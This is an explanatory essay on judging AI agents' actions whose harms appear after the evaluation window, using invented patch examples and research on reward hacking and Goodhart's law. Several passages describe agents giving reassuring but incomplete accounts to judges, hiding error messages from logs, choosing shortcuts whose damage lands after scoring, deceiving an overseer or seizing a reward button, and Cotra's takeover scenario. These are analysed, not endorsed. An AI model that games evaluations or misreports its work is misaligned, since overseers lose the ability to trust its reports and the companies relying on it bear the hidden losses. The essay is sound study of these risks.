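# Judging AI actions whose consequences appear after the evaluation has ended

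## Why training scores actions before their effects are known

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as editing a program, sending messages or running an experiment. Developers train agents by letting them attempt tasks and scoring the attempts, usually within minutes or hours. Some effects of an action take far longer to appear. An agent's change to a payroll program can pass every test on the day it is written, then cause the program to miscalculate everyone's tax at the end of the financial year. The evaluation window is the time between an action and when its score becomes final, and a late consequence is an effect that appears after the window has closed.

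A developer who cares about late consequences can score an action in two ways. The first is immediate judgement, in which a human or language model, called the judge, scores the action at once based on what it expects to follow. The second is delayed outcome feedback, in which the developer waits until some of the late consequences have appeared and then computes or corrects the score. Short evaluation windows are common largely because of how training works.

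### What a reward does

Reinforcement learning is the method that turns scores into behaviour. Composer 2, a model for software engineering, is a recent example. The Cursor Research Team, in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), describe a first phase of further pretraining, which improves the model's knowledge and coding ability, and then a phase of large-scale reinforcement learning. In outline, that kind of training goes like this:

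1. The agent receives a task, say a bug report and a copy of the code.
2. It makes several attempts, which differ because the model picks its words and commands partly at random.
3. A grader gives each attempt a number, the reward.
4. The training program adjusts the model so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and attempts with below-average rewards less likely.

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts to fix a bug. The three that succeed get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0, so the average is 0.375. Each success is 0.625 above the average and each failure is 0.375 below it. The sign of this difference determines whether training makes the attempt's actions more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. The change for one attempt is proportional to (r − b) ∇ log π(a | s), where r is the reward, b is the average reward, and π(a | s) is the probability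 of action a in situation s under the policy, which is the system's trained behaviour. The factor ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the model's internal numbers to make the action more likely.

In this scheme, r is the only source of information about an action's worth during training. A loss that nobody has included in r by the time of the adjustment counts as zero, however large it turns out to be. A judge can include a forecast of the loss in r, and an immediate judgement depends on that forecast.

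### Long tasks, short windows

AI agents are now given tasks that would take a person hours or even days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Later OpenAI estimates appear in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In October, agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the rise may come from researchers choosing better which tasks to delegate.

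The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. METR fits a curve of success against human working time and reads off the point where it crosses 50%. The result measures how difficult a task the agent can complete, not how long anyone checks whether the work holds up. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish what would take a person a day, and a grader may score it, within a couple of hours. A sixteen-hour horizon is therefore no evidence that the agent's code will still run properly months later.

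METR also chose self-contained tasks with success criteria that a program can check. Most jobs are messier, and METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it scored their work holistically. METR's staff have since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage of that update, connects this difficulty to training. According to the article, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

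### How a judge reaches a verdict

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has useful terms for testing agents. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance, and one task can have several graders. A grader can pass a bad performance or fail a good one. Anthropic mentions an agent that failed an evaluation as written even though it had found a better solution for the user.

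When nobody can write down a rule for success, the grader is often a language model. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) gives the simplest version of this as ŷ = J(x, C). The judge J receives the thing under evaluation, x, and a context C, which may hold a marking scheme, reference answers or examples. It returns a verdict ŷ, which can be a score, a preference between two candidates or a written critique. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, to filter training data and as rewards in reinforcement learning, so a policy can pick up the judge's flaws. The January version of the survey lists some known flaws, including favoring long answers and answers that resemble the judge's own output.

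This arrangement limits the judge to x and C. Suppose an agent has moved a customer database to a new server, and its transcript ends with a message that the move is complete. A judge that reads only the transcript can assess whether the message is plausible, but it may have no way to tell whether the new server has all the customer records.

Developers have therefore begun to build judges that are agents themselves. An agentic judge in this case could count the rows in both databases, open a few records and rerun a critical step before deciding. A survey by You and colleagues describes the procedure as a loop. At step t the judge has a state s_t, a summary of what it has found so far. It carries out a check a_t and gets back an observation o_t, and a rule u combines them with the current state to produce the next one, s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t). When the checking stops, at step T, the verdict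 is ŷ = g(s_T), where g turns the accumulated findings into a score. Some systems follow a fixed list of checks, while others choose each check based on the last result. The most common checks in a sample of 34 judges with tools were running code and searching for documents. The survey found no consistent gain from the extra effort across five agentic judges and three shared benchmarks, although those benchmarks mostly test agreement with preferences and may miss the benefits of gathering evidence.

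The T in that formula matters most for late consequences, because every observation comes back before the verdict. A judge can query the database's current state, but no tool can show it what the database will contain in June. It can run a simulation, for instance by sending the server six months' worth of simulated traffic in an hour, as good engineers do. But the simulation is only as good as someone's guess about conditions in June.

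### Process and outcomes

Feedback can also be process-based or outcomes-based. Process-based feedback scores an action by examining the action and the reasons for it, without using its results. For example, a reviewer might read a patch (a small change to a program) that stops a crash, notice that the new code catches every error and discards the error message, and give it a low mark without running anything. Outcomes-based feedback scores an action by its measured results. A test program might run 200 tests on the same patch, find that all of them pass, and give it full marks.

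The distinction between process and outcome is different from the one between immediate and delayed, though people sometimes confuse them. A test suite measures outcomes within seconds, but only early ones, and code that passes every test on the first afternoon can still cause a lot of trouble later. An agentic judge usually mixes process and outcome evidence, since it may read the agent's reasoning and also run the code.

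### Three ways a consequence goes missing

Lateness is only one reason why the score can omit something that matters. The score misses the payroll error purely because the error shows up late. The company that uses the program will notice the wrong tax figures, and its engineers will quickly find the faulty line, but only months after training has used the reward to update the model.

An action can also have prompt effects on people outside the record. For example, an agent might make its company's app feel faster by having it fetch data from a free public server every second instead of every hour. The volunteers who run that server get a larger bill the same week. The transcript has nothing about them, and the company's measurements show only a faster app, so the judge sees an improvement.

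Other effects are easy to see but hard to trace to the actions that caused them. Suppose a company accepts 300 patches over three months from several agents and a dozen engineers, and at the end its program takes twice as long to start. The company can measure the slowdown, but it may be impossible to say exactly which patches caused it and how much each contributed, because some do harm only in combination. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Unless the developer can solve it, they can't tell which agents' rewards to lower.

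These gaps need different repairs. Waiting deals with lateness, but the volunteers will still be missing from the company's records in a year. Someone has to widen the records to include them. Tracing a cause requires a comparison, such as installing a patch on a random half of the company's machines and watching both halves. A single action can need all three repairs. If an agent's change to a shared library slowly weakens the security of other firms' products, the harm is late, affects strangers and mixes with the effects of everything else those firms have installed.

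### Why training cannot simply wait

Suppose a company scores its coding agent's patches only after they have been in use for six months. If the agent writes patches in January, the scores arrive in July. The company then trains the agent on those scores, but it can't score the retrained agent's patches until the following January, so it gets two rounds of feedback a year.

Cursor trains its Composer models on users' interactions with the current version. Each cycle takes about five hours, including a check for regressions before release. The rewards come from quick signals, such as whether the user kept a suggested edit, according to a course by the teaching site Daily Dose of DS. About 876 cycles of that length would fit into six months if run back to back.

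Speed also keeps the data on-policy, meaning that the model being trained is the same one that produced the data. Cursor reports that even with on-policy data, the training signal is noisy and requires large batches. Data from an older model would make training even harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

A standard correction for old data is to weight each action by the new policy's probability of taking it divided by the old policy's. This can work well for a single action, but an agent's attempt is a chain of actions, and the ratios multiply. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 100 steps, the attempt gets a weight of 1.1 to the power of 100, or roughly 13,800, and a single transcript can outweigh thousands of others. Weighting also can't supply results for actions that the old policy never tried.

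Six months is also long enough for a developer to replace a model. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR estimated the newer model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, compared with about five hours for the older one. METR's log of published measurements lists four successive OpenAI models between November 2025 and April 2026. A verdict in July on patches from January is therefore likely to concern a model that its developer has already replaced, perhaps more than once. The verdict still has some value, since code that corrupts data is bad whichever model writes it, but it is a poor guide to how the current model behaves, because that model may no longer make the old mistake and may make a new one.

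A company could stagger the work and each day score the patches from exactly six months earlier. After the first half-year, results would come in daily. This is sensible and solves the problem of quantity, but the results would still be for six-month-old patches. If the July training introduced a bad habit, evidence of its six-month effects would not begin to arrive until January.

### Three patches

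An invented case with round numbers in arbitrary units lets us compare scoring methods exactly. Here, an agent can choose one of three patches to speed up a company's order system.

Patch A skips a clean-up routine. The gain in speed is worth 10 and is visible at once, but old files pile up. If orders grow faster than planned, which has a 20% chance of happening, the disk fills in month six and the system drops orders, a loss of 100. Patch B keeps the routine and makes a safer change with a smaller gain, worth 7. Patch C takes the same shortcut as patch A but also compresses the old files, so the disk would fill in month twelve instead. The chance of failure and the size of the loss are the same as for patch A.

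| Patch | Visible gain | Possible late loss | Chance of the loss | When it comes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 20% | month 6 | −10 |
| B | 7 | none | 0% | never | 7 |
| C | 10 | 100 | 20% | month 12 | −10 |

The expected value is the visible gain minus the chance of the loss times its size, so for patches A and C it is 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10. If 100 companies installed patch A, about 80 would gain 10 and about 20 would lose a net 90. On average, patch B is worth 17 more to a company than patch A or C.

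## Theory: what an immediate judgement rewards

The disk has plenty of room on the day the agent writes patch A. A judge who scores the patch that day can measure the gain in speed but has to guess what will happen in month six. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI systems on human feedback, has argued that such guesses are unavoidable for any consequence far enough in the future.

### The reward has to carry a forecast

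In Christiano's example, someone who cares only about human happiness may still want an AI system to help with basic science, because the science could improve cancer treatment. Reinforcement learning could in principle find the right research choices by rewarding happiness whenever it arrives, but this takes many rounds of trial and error, and the rewards from each round might take 40 years to arrive. Christiano concludes that no agent can learn such long dependencies this way. The reward therefore has to reflect what the overseer, his word for the judge, expects to happen in the long run.

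The overseer then has to predict what will follow from an action and decide how good that would be. The developer can help with the prediction by carrying out the action, watching for a day or a week, and telling the overseer what happens. Some researchers also show the overseer a simulated future before it scores the action.

Long-range predictions are noisy, so the way the developer phrases the question matters. Christiano imagines an overseer who estimates how happy Alice will be in a year if she drinks a cup of coffee and if she doesn't, then subtracts one estimate from the other. Each estimate has an error far larger than any effect of the coffee, so the difference is mostly noise. Asking directly which choice is better may let the shared errors cancel. A judge comparing patches A and B needs to predict only how each patch would perform if orders jumped, not next year's profits.

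### Scoring the patches on the first afternoon

Suppose the judge knows that a full disk would reduce a patch's value by 100 and is unsure only how likely that is. If the judge believes the chance is p, it scores patch A at 10 − 100p and patch B at 7. Patch B scores higher when p is above 3%.

The true chance is 20%, so the judge can underestimate the risk by a factor of six and still choose the right patch. Immediate judgement is attractive mainly because the judge can make this choice without waiting to see whether the disk fills. A judge who believes the true figure gives both patch A and patch C a score of −10 on the first afternoon, because the score doesn't depend on when the disk fills.

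Now suppose the agent submits patch A with a short account of its work, in which it mentions that the disk is only 30% full but leaves out how fast orders are growing. Every sentence in the account may be true, but the judge's belief falls to 2%, so patch A now scores 8 and wins. That score is 18 points higher than it would be if the judge believed the true figure, although the disk is just as likely to fill.

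In this arithmetic, the agent earns one point of reward for each percentage point it takes off the judge's belief that the patch is unsafe, whether it has made the patch safer or only made it sound safer. Making it sound safer is usually easier. The agent doesn't need to intend this, because reassuring accounts score higher and training therefore makes them more likely.

Agents' explanations can also help a judge evaluate actions better. Christiano suggests having two agents propose different actions and rewarding each agent according to how the judge compares them. The agent that proposes patch B then gains by explaining how patch A fills the disk. This works as long as the judge can check the explanation, for instance by counting the files that one day's orders leave behind. Otherwise, the judge has no good way to choose between two confident explanations.

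### When the agent sees further than the judge

Christiano accepts that, under his solution, the overseer's competence limits what the agent can learn from the reward, because the reward is the overseer's forecast. With a human overseer, training will only produce human-level reasoning about long-term consequences.

The cap applies to what training rewards, and the agent may be able to work out more than that. Pretraining may have given it a better understanding of disks than the judge has. Suppose the agent can tell that patch A has a 20% chance of failure, while the judge believes the chance is 1%. The judge scores patch A at 9 and patch B at 7. An agent that acts on its better forecast and submits patch B loses 2 points each time. Its extra knowledge raises its score only when it uses that knowledge to predict what the judge will accept.

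A judge could respond by marking down everything it doesn't understand. That would block some bad plans, but also good ones whose benefits are hard to explain. Christiano worries that an agent trained this cautiously would fall behind agents trained less carefully, and that developers would then choose those instead. A related proposal deliberately accepts this disadvantage. As the researcher David Lindner explained on the podcast AXRP (2025), it trains agents myopically on forward-looking human approval, so that plans humans can't follow earn no reward.

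To get past the cap, Christiano proposes treating good reasoning as a short-term task. A human who can't judge a forecast for next year may still be able to judge one step of the reasoning behind it. For the patches, the steps might be to list everything that writes to the disk, measure how much each adds per order, and calculate how many orders would fill the disk. A judge can check each step within minutes. The developer trains the agent on such steps and then lets it reason for much longer than any human would, which should produce better forecasts than the judge could make alone. The agent can then serve as the judge for the next round of training.

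I find no reason in the patch example to think this can't work, but it has limits.

If an agent gets each step of a forecast right 98% of the time and the forecast needs 20 steps, it gets all of them right only about 67% of the time, unless later steps catch earlier mistakes. The agent also can't work out whether orders will grow faster than planned by reasoning about disks, so it needs evidence about the business for that part of the forecast.

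### An evaluator who sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when human evaluators can't see everything an agent did. In its model, a run of the agent is a sequence of states s with a true value G(s). The evaluator sees only an observation of the run, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which states produced it. The evaluator tends to prefer whichever of two runs has the higher expected value under that belief. G_obs(s) denotes this apparent value.

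The standard training method treats the evaluator as having seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, if comparisons are unlimited and observations depend on the states in a fixed way, the method favours the policy π with the highest average apparent value, J_obs(π) = E[G_obs(s)], whereas the developer wanted the one with the highest average true value, J(π) = E[G(s)].

When these two aims pick out different policies, the policy that looks best must have at least one of two faults compared with the policy that is best:

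- Deceptive inflation: the evaluator overestimates its runs by more on average, and it looks better as a result.
- Overjustification: the evaluator underestimates its runs by less on average, but the policy achieves this at a real cost.

In a simple example of deceptive inflation, an agent has to install graphics software and can hide error messages from the log. If the evaluator trusts a log with no errors too much, training rewards the agent for hiding errors. In an example of overjustification, a successful installation leaves no message, and a suspicious evaluator wonders whether the agent skipped it. Training then rewards long, detailed logs that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

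The model can represent late consequences if the sequence of states continues for a year and the observation is blank after the first day. It leaves out agents that tell the evaluator about their own results, so we can assume the judge believes from the start that patch A has a 2% risk of filling the disk. The judge then always values patch A at 8. In the 80% of cases where the disk never fills, the patch is worth 10, and the judge underestimates it by 2. In the other 20%, it is worth −90, and the judge overestimates it by 98. The average overestimate is 0.2 × 98 = 19.6, compared with zero for patch B. Since patch A also looks better than patch B, an agent that chooses it meets the definition of deceptive inflation, whether or not it intends to deceive.

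Lang and colleagues also describe an ideal evaluator who knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about its effects. For that evaluator, average apparent value equals average true value, even without observations. Real judges fall far short of this ideal, but a judge with good records of how often similar shortcuts have failed comes somewhat closer to it.

Another remedy is to give the training method information about what the evaluator could and couldn't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their installation examples. The standard method missed the best policy in all four, and the adjusted method found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. This remedy is limited because different sets of values can lead to exactly the same feedback. If a successful installation looks the same with and without hidden error messages,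 nobody can infer from the evaluator's choices how much they would mind the hiding.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends this idea, discussing a simulated robot hand that hovered in front of a ball and won praise from evaluators who thought it had grasped the ball. A developer who knows what the evaluators believed can credit the praise to grasping instead of hovering. Lang and Forré propose using large AI models to represent such beliefs, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested this. For late consequences, the method could at best recover the judge's values. It might establish that the judge approved of a patch with a 2% risk, but someone would still have to discover that patch A's risk is 20%.

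### Picking the best-looking of a hundred

A judge's errors matter more when the judge picks a winner from many candidates. Suppose each candidate has a true value G and a score M = G + ξ, where ξ is the judge's error, and G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. With 100 candidates, the highest score is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.5. Because G and ξ have the same spread, each contributes half of the winning score on average, so the winner's true value averages about 1.8.

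Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. They point out that no inexact measure can avoid it. Still, the effect is fairly mild. The winner's true value is about half its score, which is better than the average of 0 for a candidate picked at random. A perfect judge would have found a candidate worth 2.5.

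The picture changes if the judge scores only the visible value V and the late value L tends to move against it. How well early measurements predict late results is a question for statistics, but the consequence for selection is simple. If V and L are jointly normal and measured from their averages, the expected total value of a candidate with visible value V is

E[V + L | V] = V × (1 + ρ × sd(L)/sd(V)),

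where ρ is the correlation between V and L, and sd means standard deviation. If V and L are unrelated, the factor in brackets is 1, and choosing a high V is a good idea even though the judge ignores the future. If ρ is −0.6 and L varies twice as much as V, the factor is 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2. Every extra unit of visible value then comes with an expected loss of 0.2 overall.

| Candidates | Winning score, independent errors | True value of the winner | Winning visible value, ρ = −0.6 | Expected total value |
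|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | −0.6 |

A longer search finds better candidates when the errors are independent, though their quality improves less than their scores do. With the negative correlation, it finds worse candidates with higher scores. Reinforcement learning applies similar pressure round by round.

The factor can turn negative only if late value varies more than visible value, because a correlation can't go below −1. So the danger is greatest where the late stakes are large compared with the early gains, as they are for patch A.

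Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove more generally that when the goal and the error are correlated and normally distributed, harder selection keeps raising the goal as long as the goal varies more than the error. They call this case benign, although the score becomes less and less useful for telling the top candidates apart. The example with ρ = −0.6 fails their condition because, if V has variance 1, the goal V + L has variance 2.6 and the error, which is the missing L, has variance 4.

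Normal distributions also make huge errors very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) considers heavy-tailed errors, where most are small but a few are enormous. Candidates with enormous errors in their favour then fill the top of the ranking, and beyond some point, harder selection can lower the true value of the candidates chosen. By the paper's rule of thumb for such errors, if scores and true values have a correlation of 0.9, a judge shouldn't select more narrowly than the top 49% of candidates. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The best-of-100 example above works with a correlation of only 0.71 because its errors are normal.

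In the worst case, the largest errors fall on the worst candidates, and the expected true value of the selected candidates drops without limit. A judge who overlooks a deleted backup makes roughly this kind of error, because they overestimate the action's value by as much as the loss.

### Where a negative correlation comes from

With patch A, skipping the clean-up causes both the gain and the loss. Many other shortcuts do the same, such as leaving out a security check or copying code instead of reorganising it. Careful design can push the correlation the other way, because clear code is often both faster to run and easier to maintain.

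Limited resources are a more general cause. The philosopher Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization* with two valuable things, x and y, whose total value is x + y. Resources limit them to combinations where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. Let x be speed, which the judge measures, and y be durability, which it doesn't. Starting from x = 3 and y = 3, with a total of 6, an agent can use spare resources to raise speed to 3.58, which raises the total to 6.58. Increasing speed further takes resources from durability. At a speed of 4, durability is down to 2 and the total is back to 6. At the maximum speed of about 4.25, durability is 0 and the total is 4.25.

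This suggests that the correlation may get worse as an agent improves. A weak agent can find many changes that make a program faster without making anything else worse. Once it has used those up, most of the remaining gains in speed come from changes that worsen something the judge doesn't measure.

Neth builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 proof that maximising a measure of this sort eventually drives everything it omits to its lowest possible level, provided that improving anything uses up resources. Whether the world ends up worse than it started depends on the starting point. From x = 2 and y = 2, for example, the same push for speed raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Neth's most promising remedy is to stop optimising when things start to get worse, which requires someone to notice the decline. If durability shows up only after a year, the total still appears to be rising long after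 it has begun to fall.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply similar reasoning to AI agents, borrowing from economists' work on employees whose bosses can measure only part of their job. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort between several aspects of quality, and aspect i has a true importance w_i. A number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. If the evaluation covers aspect i with a reward weight r_i, the agent acts as if the aspect's importance were λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i. If the evaluation leaves the aspect out, the agent acts as if its importance were only (1 − λ)w_i. They prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into the aspects left out, and that total value falls below the best achievable.

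The loss can vary a lot, however. For example, two aspects might be equally important, with the evaluation covering only one of them, r equal to w, and quality growing with the square root of effort. If λ is 0.5, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the covered aspect instead of 50%, but total value is only 5% below the best. If λ is 0.9, it puts in 99%, and total value is 23% below the best. The proof also assumes that each unit of effort serves just one aspect, which is too pessimistic for things like clear code.

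A judge can cover an aspect and still give it too little weight. For example, a judge who puts the risk of a late loss at 2% when it is really 20% counts that loss at a tenth of its proper weight. In Wang and Huang's model, an agent can neglect an aspect that the evaluation covers if the aspect's reward weight is below its true importance.

Wang and Huang add that evaluation gets harder as agents gain tools, because tools can interact. If each tool needs one check and each pair of tools needs another, 5 tools need 15 checks and 100 tools need 5,050. A developer who can run three checks per tool would complete all the checks for 5 tools but only 6% of them for 100. How much this matters depends on what the missing checks would have found, since many pairs of tools may never cause trouble.

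### Getting what we measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) extends the problem from single actions to whole societies. The first part of the essay contrasts goals that are easy to measure with related goals that are hard to measure. For example, persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them work out what is true, and reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime. People can pursue easily measured goals by trying many strategies and keeping what works, but pursuing the others requires understanding why an action will turn out well. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goals, because it can search through far more strategies than people can.

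He argues that people would correct the measures for a while, but that the system would eventually become too complex for them to understand, and the corrections would themselves come from trial and error on easy measurements. Companies might make profits by manipulating customers, and police forces might make people feel safe by hiding their own failures. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

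Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* that simple systems trained on narrow measurements probably could not manipulate a society that was trying to stop them. Such manipulation would take general reasoning over long periods, and an AI system capable of it should also be able to learn vaguer and better goals, such as following the intent of an instruction. In the discussion that followed, Ngo also distinguished the feedback that trains a system from the measurements people use to check on it after release. Training feedback has to take little time and effort to collect. Later checks can take years and occupy whole academic disciplines, and a system that has never trained on them has had little chance to learn how to fool them.

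Christiano expected a smaller gap between the measurements used in training and those used in later checks, because developers will try to train on whatever they later check. He thought that collecting 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans was quite realistic. He also considered a case where training used human ratings after a week, later checks used ratings after a year, and people really cared about ratings after a hundred years. He saw a significant chance that the resulting systems would do well at one year and fail at some later point.

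Ngo is right that slow checks put little pressure on a system. Six-monthly scores come too rarely to teach an agent much about deceiving the people who give them. But an agent trained on immediate ratings could learn to produce whatever reviewers rate highly, and that habit might also get it past a slower review. Slow checks also find harm only after it has happened. A review in month six would expose patch A, but by then about a fifth of the companies that installed it would have lost their orders.

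## Theory: what delayed outcome feedback rewards

A company that waits until the end of month six to score patch A can count orders instead of forecasting their growth. The result also reflects things that nobody thought to forecast. For example, a backup program might copy every old file, so the disk fills twice as fast as the engineers expected. A judge on the first afternoon would have had to know about the backup program and think to account for it.

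Waiting also removes much of the reward for reassuring the judge. A score computed from the system's speed and the orders it dropped doesn't depend on how the agent describes its work. Waiting can also benefit an agent that understands disks better than its judge, because the agent earns 17 points more on average by choosing patch B, even if the judge would have picked patch A.

Scoring by results requires little skill from the person who gives the reward. In one thought experiment, an investor puts $100,000 in an account for an AI system to use and promises to press a reward button if the investor can later withdraw $1 billion from it. After withdrawing the money, the investor waits another year before pressing the button, so that lawyers and accountants can look for law-breaking and any victims have time to complain. The investor doesn't have to understand the system's business decisions.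 The scheme fails if the system can deceive the investor for the whole year or take control of the button.

### Luck

A single result can be lucky. If one company installs patch A and another installs patch B, patch A does better 80% of the time, because it earns 10 against patch B's 7 unless the disk fills. Over ten installations, one full disk would pull patch A's average down to 0, so its average beats patch B's only if no disk fills. The chance of that is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Over twenty installations, the chance of a misleading average falls to about 1%.

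Rare disasters take far more data to detect. Suppose a different patch also gains 10 but has a 0.1% chance of losing 20,000. Its expected value is −10, the same as patch A's. The table shows the chance that this risky patch still has a better average result than patch B.

| Installations | 20% chance of losing 100 | 0.1% chance of losing 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 11% | 99% |
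| 20 | 1% | 98% |
| 3,000 | almost 0% | 5% |

These figures assume that orders grow independently at each company. If a boom raises orders sharply everywhere at once, either every disk fills or none does, and an evaluator who checks ten installations can be misled as easily as one who checks a single installation.

Luck adds noise to training but doesn't necessarily push it in the wrong direction. Suppose the agent picks patches A and B equally often, so the average reward is −1.5. When patch A works, its reward is 11.5 above the average, and training makes the agent slightly more likely to choose it again. When it fails, its reward is 88.5 below the average, and training makes the agent less likely to choose it, with a push almost eight times as strong. Over many installations, the failures outweigh the successes, and the agent learns to choose patch A less often.

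That only works if the score records how bad a failure was. Some developers train on comparisons, which record only which of two attempts turned out better. Patch A wins four out of five comparisons with patch B, so collecting more comparisons only strengthens the case for A, which is the wrong patch.

### Sharing out the blame

A company rarely changes one thing at a time. Suppose it installs 50 patches in six months, including patch A on one system and patch B on another, and then loses 100 points when a disk fills. If nobody can trace the loss, the developer might divide it equally, at 2 points per patch. Patch A's score then falls from 10 to 8 and patch B's from 7 to 5. Patch A is still 3 points ahead, so waiting for the outcome hasn't changed how the two patches compare.

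Randomly assigning companies to install patch A or patch B can recover the difference, because the failures will show up among the companies with patch A. If nothing else changes, about 22 companies in each group would make the expected difference of 17 points twice its standard error, which measures how much such a difference varies by chance. If other changes add variation with a standard deviation of 100 points to each company's result, each group needs about 300 companies.

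Long tasks create the same difficulty within a single attempt. If each step has a 2% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 2% of 200-step attempts produce a useful result. For this reason, sceptics of long-horizon training have argued that the training signal may shrink exponentially as tasks get longer.

### Old scores for a new agent

Retraining makes the results harder to use. Suppose that in January the agent chose patches A and B equally often. By July, training on other tasks has led it to choose patch C 90% of the time, patch B 9% and patch A 1%. The standard correction for old data multiplies each result for patch A by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so a failure that was 88.5 below the average now counts as only 1.8 below. There are no results for patch C, because the January agent never tried it.

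The developer can still learn from the July results. An engineer could write a test that counts leftover files, or tell the judge how often disks filled. Facts about disks stay useful longer than facts about one version of an agent, so late results may be more useful for improving the judge's forecasts than for adjusting the agent directly.

### What a six-month score does with patch C

A six-month score ranks patch C above patch B, and more data or better tracing won't change that. With patch C, the disk doesn't fill until month twelve, so after six months patch C has scored 10 at every company and patch B has scored 7.

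| Patch | Speed only, first afternoon | Average after six months | Average after twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 10 | 10 | −10 |

A developer who switches from the first column's score to the second's stops rewarding patch A but starts favouring patch C, which has the same expected value as patch A. A twelve-month score would not favour patch C, but it would still favour a shortcut that does its damage in month thirteen. The agent doesn't have to plan this, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

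This matters more when an agent can easily postpone a harm. If most shortcuts fail within six months and few have a version like patch C, a six-month score will usually lead the agent to choose patch B.

### Rewarding now and revising later

A developer may be able to score an action immediately and revise the score later. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cold Takes, July 2022) describes a hypothetical company, Magma, that trains a very capable AI system, Alex. A reader commented that Magma would probably train Alex to care about near-term results because this is faster. Cotra replied that Magma could reward an hour-long task immediately, using its best guess, and keep revising the reward as more information came in. She thought companies would do this by default, since they would always have a usable reward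 and the AI would get better at long-range planning.

Suppose the first reward was r₀ and the revised one is r₁. Training has already made an update proportional to (r₀ − b) ∇ log π(a | s), and it now adds one proportional to (r₁ − r₀) ∇ log π(a | s). If the policy has barely changed in between, the two updates add up to roughly what r₁ would have produced from the start.

A judge who believes that patch A has a 2% risk initially scores it 8. Six months later, the developer raises the score to 10 for the 80% of companies whose disks survived and cuts it to −90 for the rest. The average revision is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 98 = −18, which brings the average score down to the correct −10.

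A revised score depends on the evidence used to revise it. In month six, a developer who looks only at losses so far would raise Patch C's score from 8 to 10. But a judge who inspects the disk at a fast-growing company would find it half full and could cut the score to −90, six months before the failure. A revised reward can thus be a new forecast based on better evidence, although it still depends on the judge's skill.

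The reader answered that such revisions might cause Alex to care about outcomes months away, which seemed fairly close to what would make it a major danger. An agent that cares about next year's score may have reason to accept a low score now in exchange for influence next year, while one that cares only about today's score has little.

Short evaluation windows offer some protection against models sacrificing early scores to improve later ones. For example, a language model could repeat one word to make its own text easier to predict, getting a few bad scores at first and excellent ones later. Models trained to predict the next word of human text don't do this, because training scores each prediction separately. Revising rewards months later removes part of that protection.

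Another reader objected that Alex would care about later edits to its score only if it wanted reward for its own sake, and not if it had learned to value something else, such as not hurting people. Cotra answered that the edits would still change Alex's behaviour, possibly by making it care more about long-run reward or something that follows from that reward. The reader accepted that Alex would come to value things over a longer period but was not convinced that those things would be bad for people.

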